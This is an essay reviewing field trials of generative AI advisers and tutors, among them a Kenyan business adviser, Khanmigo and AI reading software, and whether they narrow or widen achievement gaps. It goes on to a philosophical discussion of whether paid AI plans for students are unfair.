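People with less skill may also lose out when an AI gives them many suggestions and they have to choose among them. This seems to have happened in a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, most of whom had never used generative AI before. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions through WhatsApp. The other half got a business training guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

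On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median beforehand gained about 15 per cent, while the rest did about 8 per cent worse than similar owners without the adviser. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and tested the difference in effect directly, finding a gap of 0.27 SD (p = 0.013). The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a gap of just over 0.20 SD and a loss of nearly 10 per cent among the weaker businesses.

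Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions. A program trained to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak did no better than chance. The two groups also received similar advice, with about two dozen suggestions for the average owner, but they followed different suggestions. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business. Among those with the adviser, the figure was about 12 points higher. Such changes cost money and may not bring in enough customers to pay for themselves. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business, such as stocking a new car-wash detergent or finding another source of power during blackouts.

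Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at judging advice. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they contrast this with earlier experiments on narrow tasks such as drafting emails, where less skilled people also benefit because they can use the AI's output almost unchanged.

The evidence that the adviser widened the gap is much stronger than the evidence for why. The researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the results, and their explanation changed. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners seeking help with harder problems. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash to try something new. The experiment measured profits while owners had the adviser, so it provides no evidence about what they learned.

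Still, differences in how much judgement each task required could explain several results. In customer support, the AI suggested a reply to a particular customer, so a novice had little to decide, whereas the Spanish debaters had to choose their own arguments. A student revising alone with a chatbot also has to decide which explanation to trust and when to move on. The Taipei software made one such decision for students by choosing their next problem.

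### When the AI is wrong

A related idea is that AI helps everyone on tasks it does well, but on tasks where it makes mistakes it helps mainly those who can spot them. The experiment by Yi and colleagues offers a rough check. GPT-4o got almost all of the Python assignment right but made more mistakes in game theory. If spotting mistakes were the main advantage of strong students, they should have gained more from AI than weak students did, especially in game theory. Instead, with each step up in background, the gain from AI rose by about one exam point in Python but stayed about the same in game theory. These estimates are imprecise and the two exams may not be comparable, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

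The Turkish trial doesn't support this idea either, because the plain chatbot's frequent mistakes had no clear effect on pupils' exam answers. The idea fits programming better, where students and newcomers have trouble judging code an agent has written.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Some differences between studies may come from the tests. When most people can get nearly full marks on a task with AI, strong performers have little room to improve, so the gap shrinks. This probably happened in the experiment where students built a web game with a coding agent, but it doesn't fully explain why the gap narrowed in Argentina.

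A test that is too hard can hide what weak pupils have learned. Suppose a pupil is two years behind and a tutor teaches her to add fractions, but the exam has only algebra questions. Her score won't change, while a stronger pupil who learned some algebra will gain marks. The tutor will seem to favour strong pupils even if both pupils learned the same amount.

In Sierra Leone, the test designers partly guarded against this. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered broader material, including basics from earlier grades. The scoring also allowed for how hard each question was. But no scoring method can detect progress in skills that the test leaves out, so a test that is too hard for the weakest pupils could still explain part of the gap. The Turkish exam was also very hard, so gains or losses among the weakest pupils may have been difficult to detect.

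### Which conditions narrow or widen the gap

| Condition | Expected effect on the gap | Supporting studies | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have AI for a narrow task | Narrows in assisted performance | Noy and Zhang; Brynjolfsson and colleagues; Cruces and colleagues | Strong |
| People must choose among many AI suggestions | Widens in assisted performance | Otis and colleagues; Roldán-Monés | Moderate, and mostly from business owners |
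| A whole class studies one topic with a chatbot | Widens in learning | Google & Fab AI; World Bank | Moderate, from two trials |
| Software sets the level of each student's work | Narrows in learning | Chung and colleagues | Weak to moderate, from one trial |
| Students outsource practice without supervision | May narrow in learning, because strong students lose more | Strömberg and colleagues | Weak, and the Turkish trial was inconclusive |
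| Students differ in how well they question and check AI | Widens in learning between skilled and unskilled users | Anand and Idan; Yi and colleagues | Weak, because nobody randomised the skill |
| Schools differ in how well they guide AI use | May widen in learning between schools | Campos and Singleton | Weak, because the survey did not measure learning |
| The test is too easy or too hard | Appears to narrow if too easy, or to widen if too hard | Balepur and colleagues, for an easy task | Certain in principle, but the size is unknown in most studies |

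## Does giving every student the same AI close the gap?

A school system can remove differences in price by buying every student the same AI tool. Whether the learning gap then closes depends on how much each group uses the tool and learns from it. Researchers have given AI tutors to thousands of American schoolchildren, most of whom used them little. In two reading trials, the children who used them tended to be the stronger students.

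### Two years with Khanmigo

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khan Academy's online maths videos and exercises, used with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The trial ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

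Over a school year, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more than the others. The gain was 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. These intent-to-treat effects are below the median of 0.10 SD in Kraft's survey of education trials, but the licence cost only about $15 per student per year. Khan Academy also used scores from the test to choose each student's exercises, so the test may suit the programme unusually well. Results from the state exam, which has no such link, are not yet available.

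The programme narrowed one gap because only students who were behind received it. They started about 0.67 SD below their grade's average, so a year's gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD closed roughly a tenth of that gap.

The AI may not have caused any of the gain. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated that an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the site most efficiently. Students in the second year of the trial practised for about 10.8 hours. At those rates, practice alone would have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that includes the actual gain of 0.08 SD. But this compares two separate studies, and no group in the trial had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the tutor may still have helped a little.

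The AI tutor Khanmigo had few chances to close the gap because students rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the chat records of 563 students in the second year to their exercises. Of these students, 96 per cent wrote to Khanmigo at some point, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of her practice days. Even after a mistake in an exercise, when a tutor should be most useful, she wrote to it only 17 per cent of the time. Most messages contained little mathematics.

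| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be putting in as little effort as possible, or may be responding naturally to a tutor that keeps asking questions.

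Students originally had to click to open the chat. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open by itself, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take a more active part during practice, but the change came too late for the trial to test. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

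Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, draws a more optimistic conclusion in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He notes that his organisation did not design or run the trial, and he emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. That figure comes from the second year alone. Some students had caught up and left the remedial sessions, so the average student was in them for only 61 per cent of the year, and dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This assumes that students who leave keep no benefit from the earlier sessions. If they keep some, 0.14 is too high. The same calculation for both years together gives 0.09.

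It is unclear whether stronger students gained more in this trial, as they did with Gemini in Sierra Leone. The estimated gain per term was 0.013 SD higher for each SD of starting score, but the plausible range runs from 0.07 SD lower to 0.09 SD higher, which is very wide next to the average gain of 0.04 SD per term. The estimate for students eligible for free or cheap school meals was close to the estimate for other students, and similarly uncertain. The trial therefore rules out only very large differences between groups.

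### Reading software that many children never opened

The children in two reading trials used their AI tutor even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (*Access is Not Enough*, 2026) studied 355 primary-school children in two American districts, most from poor families. One district offered the software in an after-school programme and the other during the school day. Every child was supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week.

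The researchers randomly assigned some children to use the software in small groups with a human tutor and the rest to use it alone. The tutors were programme staff in one district and middle-school students who read well in the other. They encouraged the children, checked in with them and fixed technical problems, but left the reading instruction to the software.

| | After-school programme | During the school day |
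|---|---|---|
| Never used the software when left to work alone | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use when working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a human tutor | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |

Human tutors increased the number of stories children read by 71 per cent in one district and 80 per cent in the other, but from a very low base. Over the whole study, they added about 22 minutes of software use in the after-school programme and 98 minutes in the school-day one. The software's maker says children typically begin to benefit after about 30 minutes a week. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

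The trials can't show whether the software teaches reading, because both groups had it and neither used it enough. They also can't show why the children didn't log on. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* suggests some may have found it dull, or teachers may have given them other work, which could have been just as useful.

Among the children left to work alone, those who used the software were more often high achievers and less often in special education. Staff may have had good reasons to excuse some children with special needs, but all of these children were expected to take part when the trials began. Robinson and colleagues warn that a tool with this pattern of use could reinforce existing gaps even when every child has it. But a tool that hardly anyone uses can't affect those gaps much, because it can't move any group's average very far.

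### The five-percent problem

Low use was a problem for educational software long before chatbots. Barshay describes a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of students use a program as its makers recommend, while the rest don't log in or sit idle through sessions. The rule takes its name from Laurence Holt's article *The 5% Problem*. Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* summarises his argument that such software mostly helps students who are already strong and want to learn the subject.

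When a company compares its software's heaviest users with everyone else, the software usually looks better than it is, because the heaviest users are the students who would have worked hardest anyway. Even if the software does help the heaviest 5 per cent of users, a school that buys it for everyone gets only a twentieth of the advertised gain.

Giving every student the same AI probably does little to widen gaps when few students use it as recommended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) for students who use it as recommended, and that 8 per cent of the stronger half of a school and 2 per cent of the weaker half do so. The stronger half gains 0.024 SD on average and the weaker half 0.006, so the gap widens by only 0.018 SD, and the main problem is that the school has wasted money. The gap would widen more if use rose first among stronger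 students. If 60 per cent of the stronger half and 30 per cent of the weaker half used the program as recommended, the gap would widen by 0.09 SD.

An AI maths tutor called Goblins may have reached more students than usual. According to Barshay, schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, introduced it to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and it helped students by text, on a virtual whiteboard or by voice. Half the students solved at least two problems a week. At the end of the year, they scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar students who had used Goblins less or not at all.

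Nobody randomly assigned students to use Goblins more, so the comparison doesn't show that it caused the difference. Students who solve more problems may be more motivated. Their teachers may also differ, because some assigned Goblins to whole classes, some only to struggling students, and others ignored it. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

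The use figures are more informative, but they depend on the threshold. Two problems a week is a low bar, and only 6 per cent of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. By that standard, Goblins has the five-percent problem too. Still, it seems to have reached some English learners and students with disabilities, whom software often fails to reach. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks this is because students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages. Teachers' control over the problems may matter as much, because students who have to hand in two problems have a reason to open the program that students with only a login lack.

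### Sending human tutors to weaker students first

If weaker students are less likely to ask software for help, a school could give them more of the human help it can afford. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tried this with 635 students at a middle school in the eastern United States, in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*. The students all practised maths on IXL, a program that adjusts the difficulty of its questions. In the autumn they had only the software, and in the spring university students also joined them by video call twice a week.

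The tutors divided their time by the students' scores on the previous year's state test:

- Students below the median for their grade had one tutor for about every four students. The tutor visited each of them without being asked, for about seven and a half minutes a session.
- Students above the median shared one tutor between about ten. They worked alone and could ask for help, which came to between one and three minutes each.

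The researchers measured growth on a standard maths test as a multiple of typical national growth for the grade. These results are for students whose earlier scores were close to the median, where the two groups are most alike.

| | Autumn, software only | Spring, software and tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median, tutor visits them | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| Above the median, tutor waits for requests | 1.46 | 1.70 |

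The weaker group's growth rose by 0.99 and the stronger group's by 0.24, a difference of 0.75 (p = 0.065). Gurung and colleagues conclude that the policy helped narrow the gap.

Part of the 0.75 could be a rebound from a low winter score. The winter test ended the autumn period and began the spring one, so a group that happened to do badly on it would seem to grow slowly in the autumn and quickly in the spring. The weaker group did grow more slowly in the autumn. At the median, where the method gives its cleanest comparison, students who got visits did no better than students who had to ask. The researchers suggest that the benefit was larger for students further down, but that estimate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Inside the software, the weaker group had mastered about 2.2 fewer skills than the stronger group in the autumn and 3.7 fewer in the spring, though this change was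 not significant either.

The idea is still plausible. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students one SD below the mean gained 0.15 SD more on state tests when they had human tutors as well as software. That study matched similar students instead of randomising them. A proper test would randomly assign equally weak students to tutors who visit them or wait for them.

### National and university licences

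Several governments, universities and companies have gone ahead with much larger schemes. In February 2025, Estonia announced AI Leap, a plan to give AI tools to about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and train their teachers. The same month, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, the university version of ChatGPT, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The university's first contract cost about $17 million for 18 months, or roughly $22 per person per year. A personal ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $240 a year, although the two don't include the same things.

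Companies have also given subscriptions to students directly. In 2025 Google offered American university students a free year of its AI Pro plan, and OpenAI gave students in the United States and Canada two free months of Plus around their spring exams. Offers like these equalise access only until the free period ends, after which only students who can afford the plan can keep it. Students also have to claim the offers, and Oreopoulos and Low cite research finding that advantaged families are more likely to take up opt-in educational resources.

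The effect of these schemes on learning is hard to measure, because a launch that reaches every eligible student leaves no similar students without the tool. The University of Maryland had a comparison group because it tried its course assistant with half of 30 instructors before a wider release. Only about 15 per cent of the students with access opened the assistant.

Uptake of a general chatbot would be higher, since 95 per cent of British undergraduates already used AI in some way by late 2025. A university licence therefore probably changes which model students use more than whether they use one. In the trial with 13 AI tutors, the stronger models taught at most slightly better than the cheap ones, so a licence may equalise costs and homework marks more than learning. Those benefits can still make a licence worth buying, and $22 a head is cheap. Universities could reduce the cost further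 by sending only the hardest questions to an expensive model, as the FairTutor system does.

The British government has a narrower aim for England. It wants AI tutors to give disadvantaged pupils some of the individual help that richer families buy. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, a government announcement, says the tools will be tested in schools in 2026 and that successful ones will be available nationally from 2027. It says they could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, but that figure counts pupils who might have access. The American trials suggest that far fewer would use the tools regularly without a teacher in charge.

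The sums so far are small. Each successful company receives £300,000, and the government wanted up to eight, according to Government Technology's *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools*. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that it had chosen six by late June. The Department for Education estimated the value of the work at £1.5 million before tax, from June 2026 to May 2028. DSIT's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, classes the contracts as research and development. They pay for designing and testing the tools, so their value gives little idea of the cost of running the tools in thousands of schools.

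In *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports that experts question whether the evidence can support the government's plan, describing evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy". In its announcement, the government says private tutoring can speed up learning by up to five months, but that figure is for human tutors. In the Cambridge study of difficult maths problems, human teachers did better than an AI tutor.

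The companies will report on the tools' impact at the end of the pilot. This arrangement is weak because companies have an interest in good results and can choose measures that suit their product. *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* (Kenney, 2026) describes a research fund that may produce better evidence. It will examine, among other things, whether pupils now leave their thinking to AI. The government could also randomly choose which schools get the tools first and compare their national exam results with those of schools still waiting, split by pupils' income and prior attainment.

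### Access, class time, people and design

The evidence most clearly supports setting aside class time. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for a few hours a year, but students in the Tennessee trial practised for about half an hour a week because a teacher gave them a session for it. Most pupils in Sierra Leone's teacher-led lessons also got the hours that the researchers had asked for. A slot in the timetable wasn't enough in the reading trials, where staff could apparently let children do something else. In Tennessee and Sierra Leone, the lesson was built around the software.

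Class time also helps to equalise use, because weaker students practise even if they would not have chosen to. But it does not make them talk to the tutor, and students in Tennessee practised as intended but mostly ignored Khanmigo.

Changes in design have had mixed results. A chat window that opened by itself made no difference in Tennessee. In the NUMI maths lesson, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that an AI tutor seemed to help only when pupils needed three right answers in a row to move on. Both results come from one school district, and the second is weak, but they suggest that requiring right answers may matter more than opening the chat window automatically.

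Human help has the largest effects but costs the most. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year and costs several thousand dollars per student. Software can replace some of the tutor's time. In a year-long trial described by Gurung and colleagues, students who alternated between a human tutor and a computer program gained 0.23 SD, compared with 0.26 SD in an earlier trial with a human tutor every day. The mixed version cost 30 per cent less. The programs in these trials were mostly older practice software, so a good chatbot might replace more of the tutor's time, or it might not if students don't talk to it. Encouragement alone is a much weaker form of human help, and it added only minutes of use in the reading trials.

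A school with a fixed budget can give a little help to many students or more help to a few. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) put the cost of one programme combining human and AI tutoring at about $700 per student per year. That would buy Khan Academy and Khanmigo for about 47 students, provided the school already had staffed sessions for them. If each of the 47 gained 0.06 SD and the one tutored student gained 0.23 SD, the licences would produce more learning in total. But a student who starts 0.67 SD behind would need about 11 years to catch up at 0.06 SD a year, and about three at 0.23 SD, even if every gain lasted and her classmates gained nothing extra. For the students furthest behind, cheap software in supervised lessons is a reasonable start, and any money saved on licences would probably narrow the gap more if spent on tutors.

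## Is it unfair to sell better AI to students who can pay?

Even if a university gives every student the same AI, some will buy a stronger one. Richer students have long been able to buy more books, quieter rooms and private tutors, and few people think every such purchase is unjust. Philosophers of education disagree about which ones are.

The most permissive view, formal equality of opportunity, forbids rules that bar people because of characteristics such as race, sex or class. Paid AI plans meet this standard, since anyone with $20 can subscribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* points out that a school system could also meet it while some children got no education at all, because the standard covers rules and not resources. Most philosophers think justice requires more than formal equality.

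### Three students and two places

Suppose Amira, Ben and Chloe apply for a course that admits the two applicants with the highest exam scores. Without AI they would score 70, 68 and 66. Amira and Ben study with a free AI plan and gain 1 point each. Chloe's parents pay for a stronger plan, and she gains 4. The table compares this with three other arrangements, assuming that everyone gains the same from the same plan.

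| Arrangement | Amira | Ben | Chloe | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70 | 68 | 66 | Amira and Ben |
| Free plan for all three | 71 | 69 | 67 | Amira and Ben |
| Only Chloe has the paid plan | 71 | 69 | 70 | Amira and Chloe |
| Paid plan for all three | 74 | 72 | 70 | Amira and Ben |

When only Chloe pays, Ben learns more than he would have without AI but still loses his place. Chloe overtakes him because her plan gives her 3 points more than his gives him, and he started only 2 points ahead. If he had started 4 points ahead, he would have kept his place.

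A place on the course is a positional good, meaning its value to its holder depends on how much others have. Harry Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, which argues that such goods are more common than people recognise. A growing supply of food or medicine helps those at the bottom, but *Priority and Position* argues that a larger total of a positional good leaves the worse off where they were unless it changes their rank. In the table, giving everyone the paid plan adds 12 points of learning in total, but the same two people get in as without AI.

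*Fair Opportunity in Education* (Anderson, 2007) describes how one person's gain in educational achievement is another's loss of career prospects. But the value of education depends only partly on having more of it than other people. Students can use what they have learned even if a classmate knows more, and those who enjoy novels may enjoy them more when other people have read them too.

Overall, Ben loses little if a similar course nearby has room for him, but a great deal if the place leads to a much better income and better healthcare. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related idea from the philosopher Lesley Jacobs, "stakes fairness", which holds that the prizes for winning a competition should not be so large.

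### Equal talent, equal prospects

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed two principles that apply here. The first is fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success whatever social class they come from (quoted in Brighouse and Swift, 2009, *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*).

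Paid plans breach this principle if richer students are more likely to have them, the plans improve those students' chances, and schools or governments don't make up the difference for everyone else. The first condition is only partly met, because high earners subscribe more often but cost puts off only a minority of British undergraduates. Paid plans are less objectionable under this principle when students subscribe because of their subject or their interest in the technology.

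Whether Chloe's subscription is unfair also depends on her background. If she and Ben are equally talented and hard-working, and she gets in because her parents are richer, the result is unfair by Rawls's standard. But if Chloe comes from a poor family and started 2 points behind because her school was worse, her subscription brings her closer to the chance she should have had. Brighouse and Swift would let parents spend money to make up for an education that would otherwise be worse than other children's.

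In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls argues that a distribution can't be judged in isolation from the system that produced it, so his principles aren't meant to test each transaction. On this view, OpenAI's price list is neither just nor unjust by itself. A country could let companies charge what they like and still satisfy fair equality of opportunity by buying equivalent plans for students who can't afford them.

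### What the poorest get out of it

Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they improve the prospects of the least advantaged. He applies it to education, arguing that society may give more attention to gifted students only if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured.

Defenders of paid plans can appeal to this principle if subscriptions pay for free accounts. But they have to compare Ben's position with what it would be under other arrangements a society could realistically adopt, not just with having no AI. If a public licence could give all three students the stronger plan, Ben would score 72, and the tiers would be hard to defend as good for him.

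The least advantaged may not include any of the three applicants. Rawls suggests identifying them by income, for example as everyone who earns about as much as an unskilled worker or less. Someone in this group might never apply for the course but could benefit if Chloe became a good doctor in their town. Brighouse and Swift think whether the group benefits depends on the society. Developing Chloe's talents further could well help the least advantaged if taxes spread the gains and professionals feel an obligation to serve poorer people. She is more likely to use her advantage for herself if most new wealth goes to a few high earners.

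The two principles can conflict. Suppose subscriptions help the poorest by funding free accounts, but also give richer students better chances than equally talented poor ones. Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, so the arrangement would be unjust on his theory. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people with little talent gain nothing from a fair contest for positions they were never going to win, and would reasonably prefer a higher standard of living. Brighouse and Swift also put the interests of the worst off first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls later accepted that his ranking might be less strict than he had thought.

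### Would it help to take the paid plans away?

A government that wanted equality quickly could ban companies from selling better AI to students. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known objection to this kind of remedy, which he called the Levelling Down Objection.

Parfit starts with egalitarians who think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Suppose Ben's well-being is 50 and Chloe's is 80, and a ban on paid AI plans lowers Chloe's to 75 without changing Ben's. Because the gap is smaller, these egalitarians must say the ban made things better in at least one way, even though it helped nobody. Parfit's own example is blinding everyone who can see, which would also remove an inequality without benefiting the blind.

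Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of their values, so they would oppose such a ban overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory should also be right about which facts count in favour of an outcome. If nothing is good about lowering Chloe to 75, a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken.

He describes an alternative, the Priority View, under which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Likewise, Ben's needs are urgent because of how badly off he is, regardless of Chloe's position. People who hold this view would see no merit in a ban that didn't help Ben.

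But the objection assumes that levelling down benefits nobody, and with a positional good it can benefit someone. If Chloe loses her paid plan, Ben gets the place. Suppose the ban lowers her from 80 to 75 and raises him from 50 to 54. The total falls by 1, so someone who cares only about the sum would keep the paid plans. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would ban them if a unit of benefit to Ben counted more than 1.25 times as much as a unit to Chloe (5 ÷ 4). Parfit offers no formula for this weight and says that people must use their judgement.

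Brighouse and Swift use this feature of positional goods to make a limited case for levelling down. Cass (2023) describes a wider argument that grew out of theirs, that even people who reject equality as a goal have reason to want positional goods shared fairly equally. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, argues that Brighouse and Swift's case fails and that they neglect the benefits of education that don't depend on rank. In the example, Chloe would lose 3 points of real knowledge if her plan were taken away, which might matter to her future patients as well as to her.

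One version of egalitarianism also avoids the problem. Parfit describes people who think the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. On that view, Ben could demand a better plan for himself but not that Chloe lose hers.

### Enough for everyone

Anderson and the philosopher Debra Satz defend a different standard, adequacy, under which justice requires that everyone get a good enough education. Their idea of "enough" is demanding. Anderson, as quoted by Brighouse and Swift, defines it as being able to complete a serious four-year degree. Above that level, parents may buy their children as much extra education as they like.

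By this standard, paid AI is acceptable if students can reach the threshold without it. That seems likely in school-level maths, where students learned almost as much from cheap models as from flagship ones. It could be different on a degree course where lecturers set projects that require a coding agent that works for hours at a time. A student on a free plan might then fall below the threshold even though her skills had not declined.

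The threshold for adequacy can move because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, what counts as an adequate chance of getting into college depends on how much other applicants know. Satz (2008), in *Equality, Adequacy, and Educational Policy*, argues that adequacy already includes a certain kind of equality. An education system that completely separated poor children from rich ones would not be adequate for a democracy, however good the poor children's schools were. She would therefore have reason to worry if paid AI divided students so thoroughly that they no longer studied the same things together, but not if some students just had a faster assistant.

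Brighouse and Swift accept that adequacy matters but deny that it is enough. They imagine a school system that receives unexpected money when every child is already above the threshold. Judged by adequacy alone, no use of the money is better than another, so the government could spend it all on the children who already have the best prospects. Likewise, if an AI company gave such a country a thousand free subscriptions to its best model, it would be no injustice to give them all to the richest families. Most people would probably think that unfair, which suggests that they care about more than whether everyone has the minimum.

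### What parents may buy

Satz also disagrees with Brighouse and Swift about private tutoring, the closest older parallel to a paid AI plan. Brighouse and Swift defend parents' right to read their children bedtime stories, even though it gives them an advantage, because close relationships between parents and children are among the most important goods in life. They don't extend this defence to paying for a maths tutor, which isn't part of such a relationship. The same reasoning would apply to paying for a stronger chatbot.

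Satz objects that many parents pay for lessons because they value learning or because their child is bored at school, not to get ahead of other children. She adds that the restriction would be hardest on families where both parents work and nobody has time to help with homework. Those families may also be among the most likely to want an AI tutor.

Brighouse and Swift reply that parents who value learning for its own sake could help provide it for all children, or for those who would otherwise get less than their fair share. They accept that parents may sometimes need to relieve a child's boredom or unhappiness for the sake of their relationship with the child. Beyond such cases, they think children's interest in a fair chance outweighs parents' interest in spending as they choose.

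The argument that paid help is unfair is stronger against expensive tutoring than against a $20 AI subscription. A tutor's hours with one child are hours another child could have had, whereas an AI company can usually serve both. Most of what a student learns from paid AI therefore takes nothing from anyone else, so the complaint has to rest on things students compete for, such as grades and admission places.

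### The case for paid plans

One argument for charging some students is that their money keeps the service free for others. Freiman makes a similar argument about schools in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*. He thinks people who give priority to the worse off should oppose a cap on education spending, because rich parents' determination to help their own children can also benefit poorer ones. Poorer students benefit in the same way if richer parents' subscriptions pay for better models that free users also get.

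Paid plans can fund free accounts only if subscribers pay more than they cost to serve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $20 subscriber uses $12 of computing a month and a free user 50 cents. The remaining $8 would support 16 free users. If the subscriber uses $25 of computing, the company loses $5 on her and has nothing left over for free users. OpenAI's decision in September to cut the usage included in its $200 plan suggests that heavy users are expensive. Business customers, advertisers or investors could also be paying for free accounts. To show who pays, companies would have to publish income and computing costs for each plan.

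A second argument is that strong models eventually reach free users. In March 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to subscribers. In May 2024, it gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, a newer model that was at least comparable. That 14-month delay is short for someone learning chemistry in her own time, but too long for a student whose final exams fall within it. Subscribers have usually moved on to something better by then, so free users gain in absolute terms but not relative to subscribers.

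The comparison with human tutors is more persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that wealthier American parents pay for tutoring, extracurricular activities and admissions coaching, which can put other applicants at a significant disadvantage. Private tutoring was also common among pupils in the Turkish chatbot trial, and intensive tutoring costs far more than an AI subscription.

A paid AI plan seems to add much less learning than a human tutor, about 0.07 SD in the trial with 13 AI tutors. If the share of families buying human tutoring were 10 percentage points higher among the rich than the poor, and each tutored child gained a typical 0.3 SD over a year, the learning gap would widen by 0.03 SD. The same 10-point difference in AI subscriptions would widen it by 0.007 SD. The comparison is rough because the tutoring figure covers a year and the AI figure a single hour, but a society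 that allows private tutoring has little reason to restrict paid chatbots first.

Existing inequality in access to tutors doesn't make paid AI plans fair. It matters more whether students use subscriptions instead of tutors or in addition to them. If families who can afford a subscription but not a tutor use AI to catch up with those who have tutors, paid AI could narrow the gap between rich and middle-income students while widening the one between middle-income students and poor students, whose families can afford neither.

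### The case against paid plans

Small differences in learning can still decide who gets a place. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places, and 200 of them pay for AI but are otherwise like the rest. With no advantage, payers would get 20 places on average. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.07 SD would give them 22 places, and an advantage of 0.2 SD would give them 26. These numbers are small, but two to six applicants would lose places because others had paid for AI.

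Paid AI may more easily change who gets a place where applicants submit work done at home, because a stronger model can raise marks without adding any knowledge. Chloe's 4 points would then come only from the AI her parents had bought, and free users would lose places to people who knew no more than they did.

Teachers could also raise their standards after seeing better work. If half of a class hands in a polished, working app, the teacher may expect one from everyone next year. The benefit of better AI would then become positional even in a course that gives a top grade to everyone who earns one, because a student on the free plan would get a lower mark than before for the same work. Researchers could test for this by mixing old essays in with new ones and checking whether teachers give the old ones lower marks than they originally received.

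If teachers instead mark down work they suspect is AI-written, as admissions officers did with essays, a paid plan could lower a student's marks, at least when its help is easy to spot.

The most serious worry is that early advantages grow. A student who gets into a selective school at 11 may have better teachers and more ambitious classmates for the next seven years. Brighouse and Swift write that well-prepared children help one another learn, their parents raise money, and talented teachers like to teach them. Private schooling gives some idea of the scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, about 10 per cent of American pupils attend private schools, but at some highly selective universities nearly 30 per cent or more of new students came from them. Some of that difference reflects family wealth and selection by the schools, so it can't all be due to early advantages growing.

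How much small yearly gains from AI would add up depends on how much of them lasts. If a paid plan added 0.07 SD in each of five school years and none of it faded, a subscriber would finish 0.35 SD ahead. If half of the accumulated gain faded each year, she would finish about 0.14 SD ahead. She could also end up behind if the stronger model led her to outsource more of her homework.

### Two facts that decide most cases

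These theories disagree more in principle than about actual cases, because much depends on whether the stronger model improves learning and whether the benefit is positional, meaning that its value to one student depends on how much other students have.

| | Students are not competing | Students compete for limited places |
|---|---|---|
| **The paid model improves learning** | Payers gain and others lose nothing | Payers gain, and some others lose places |
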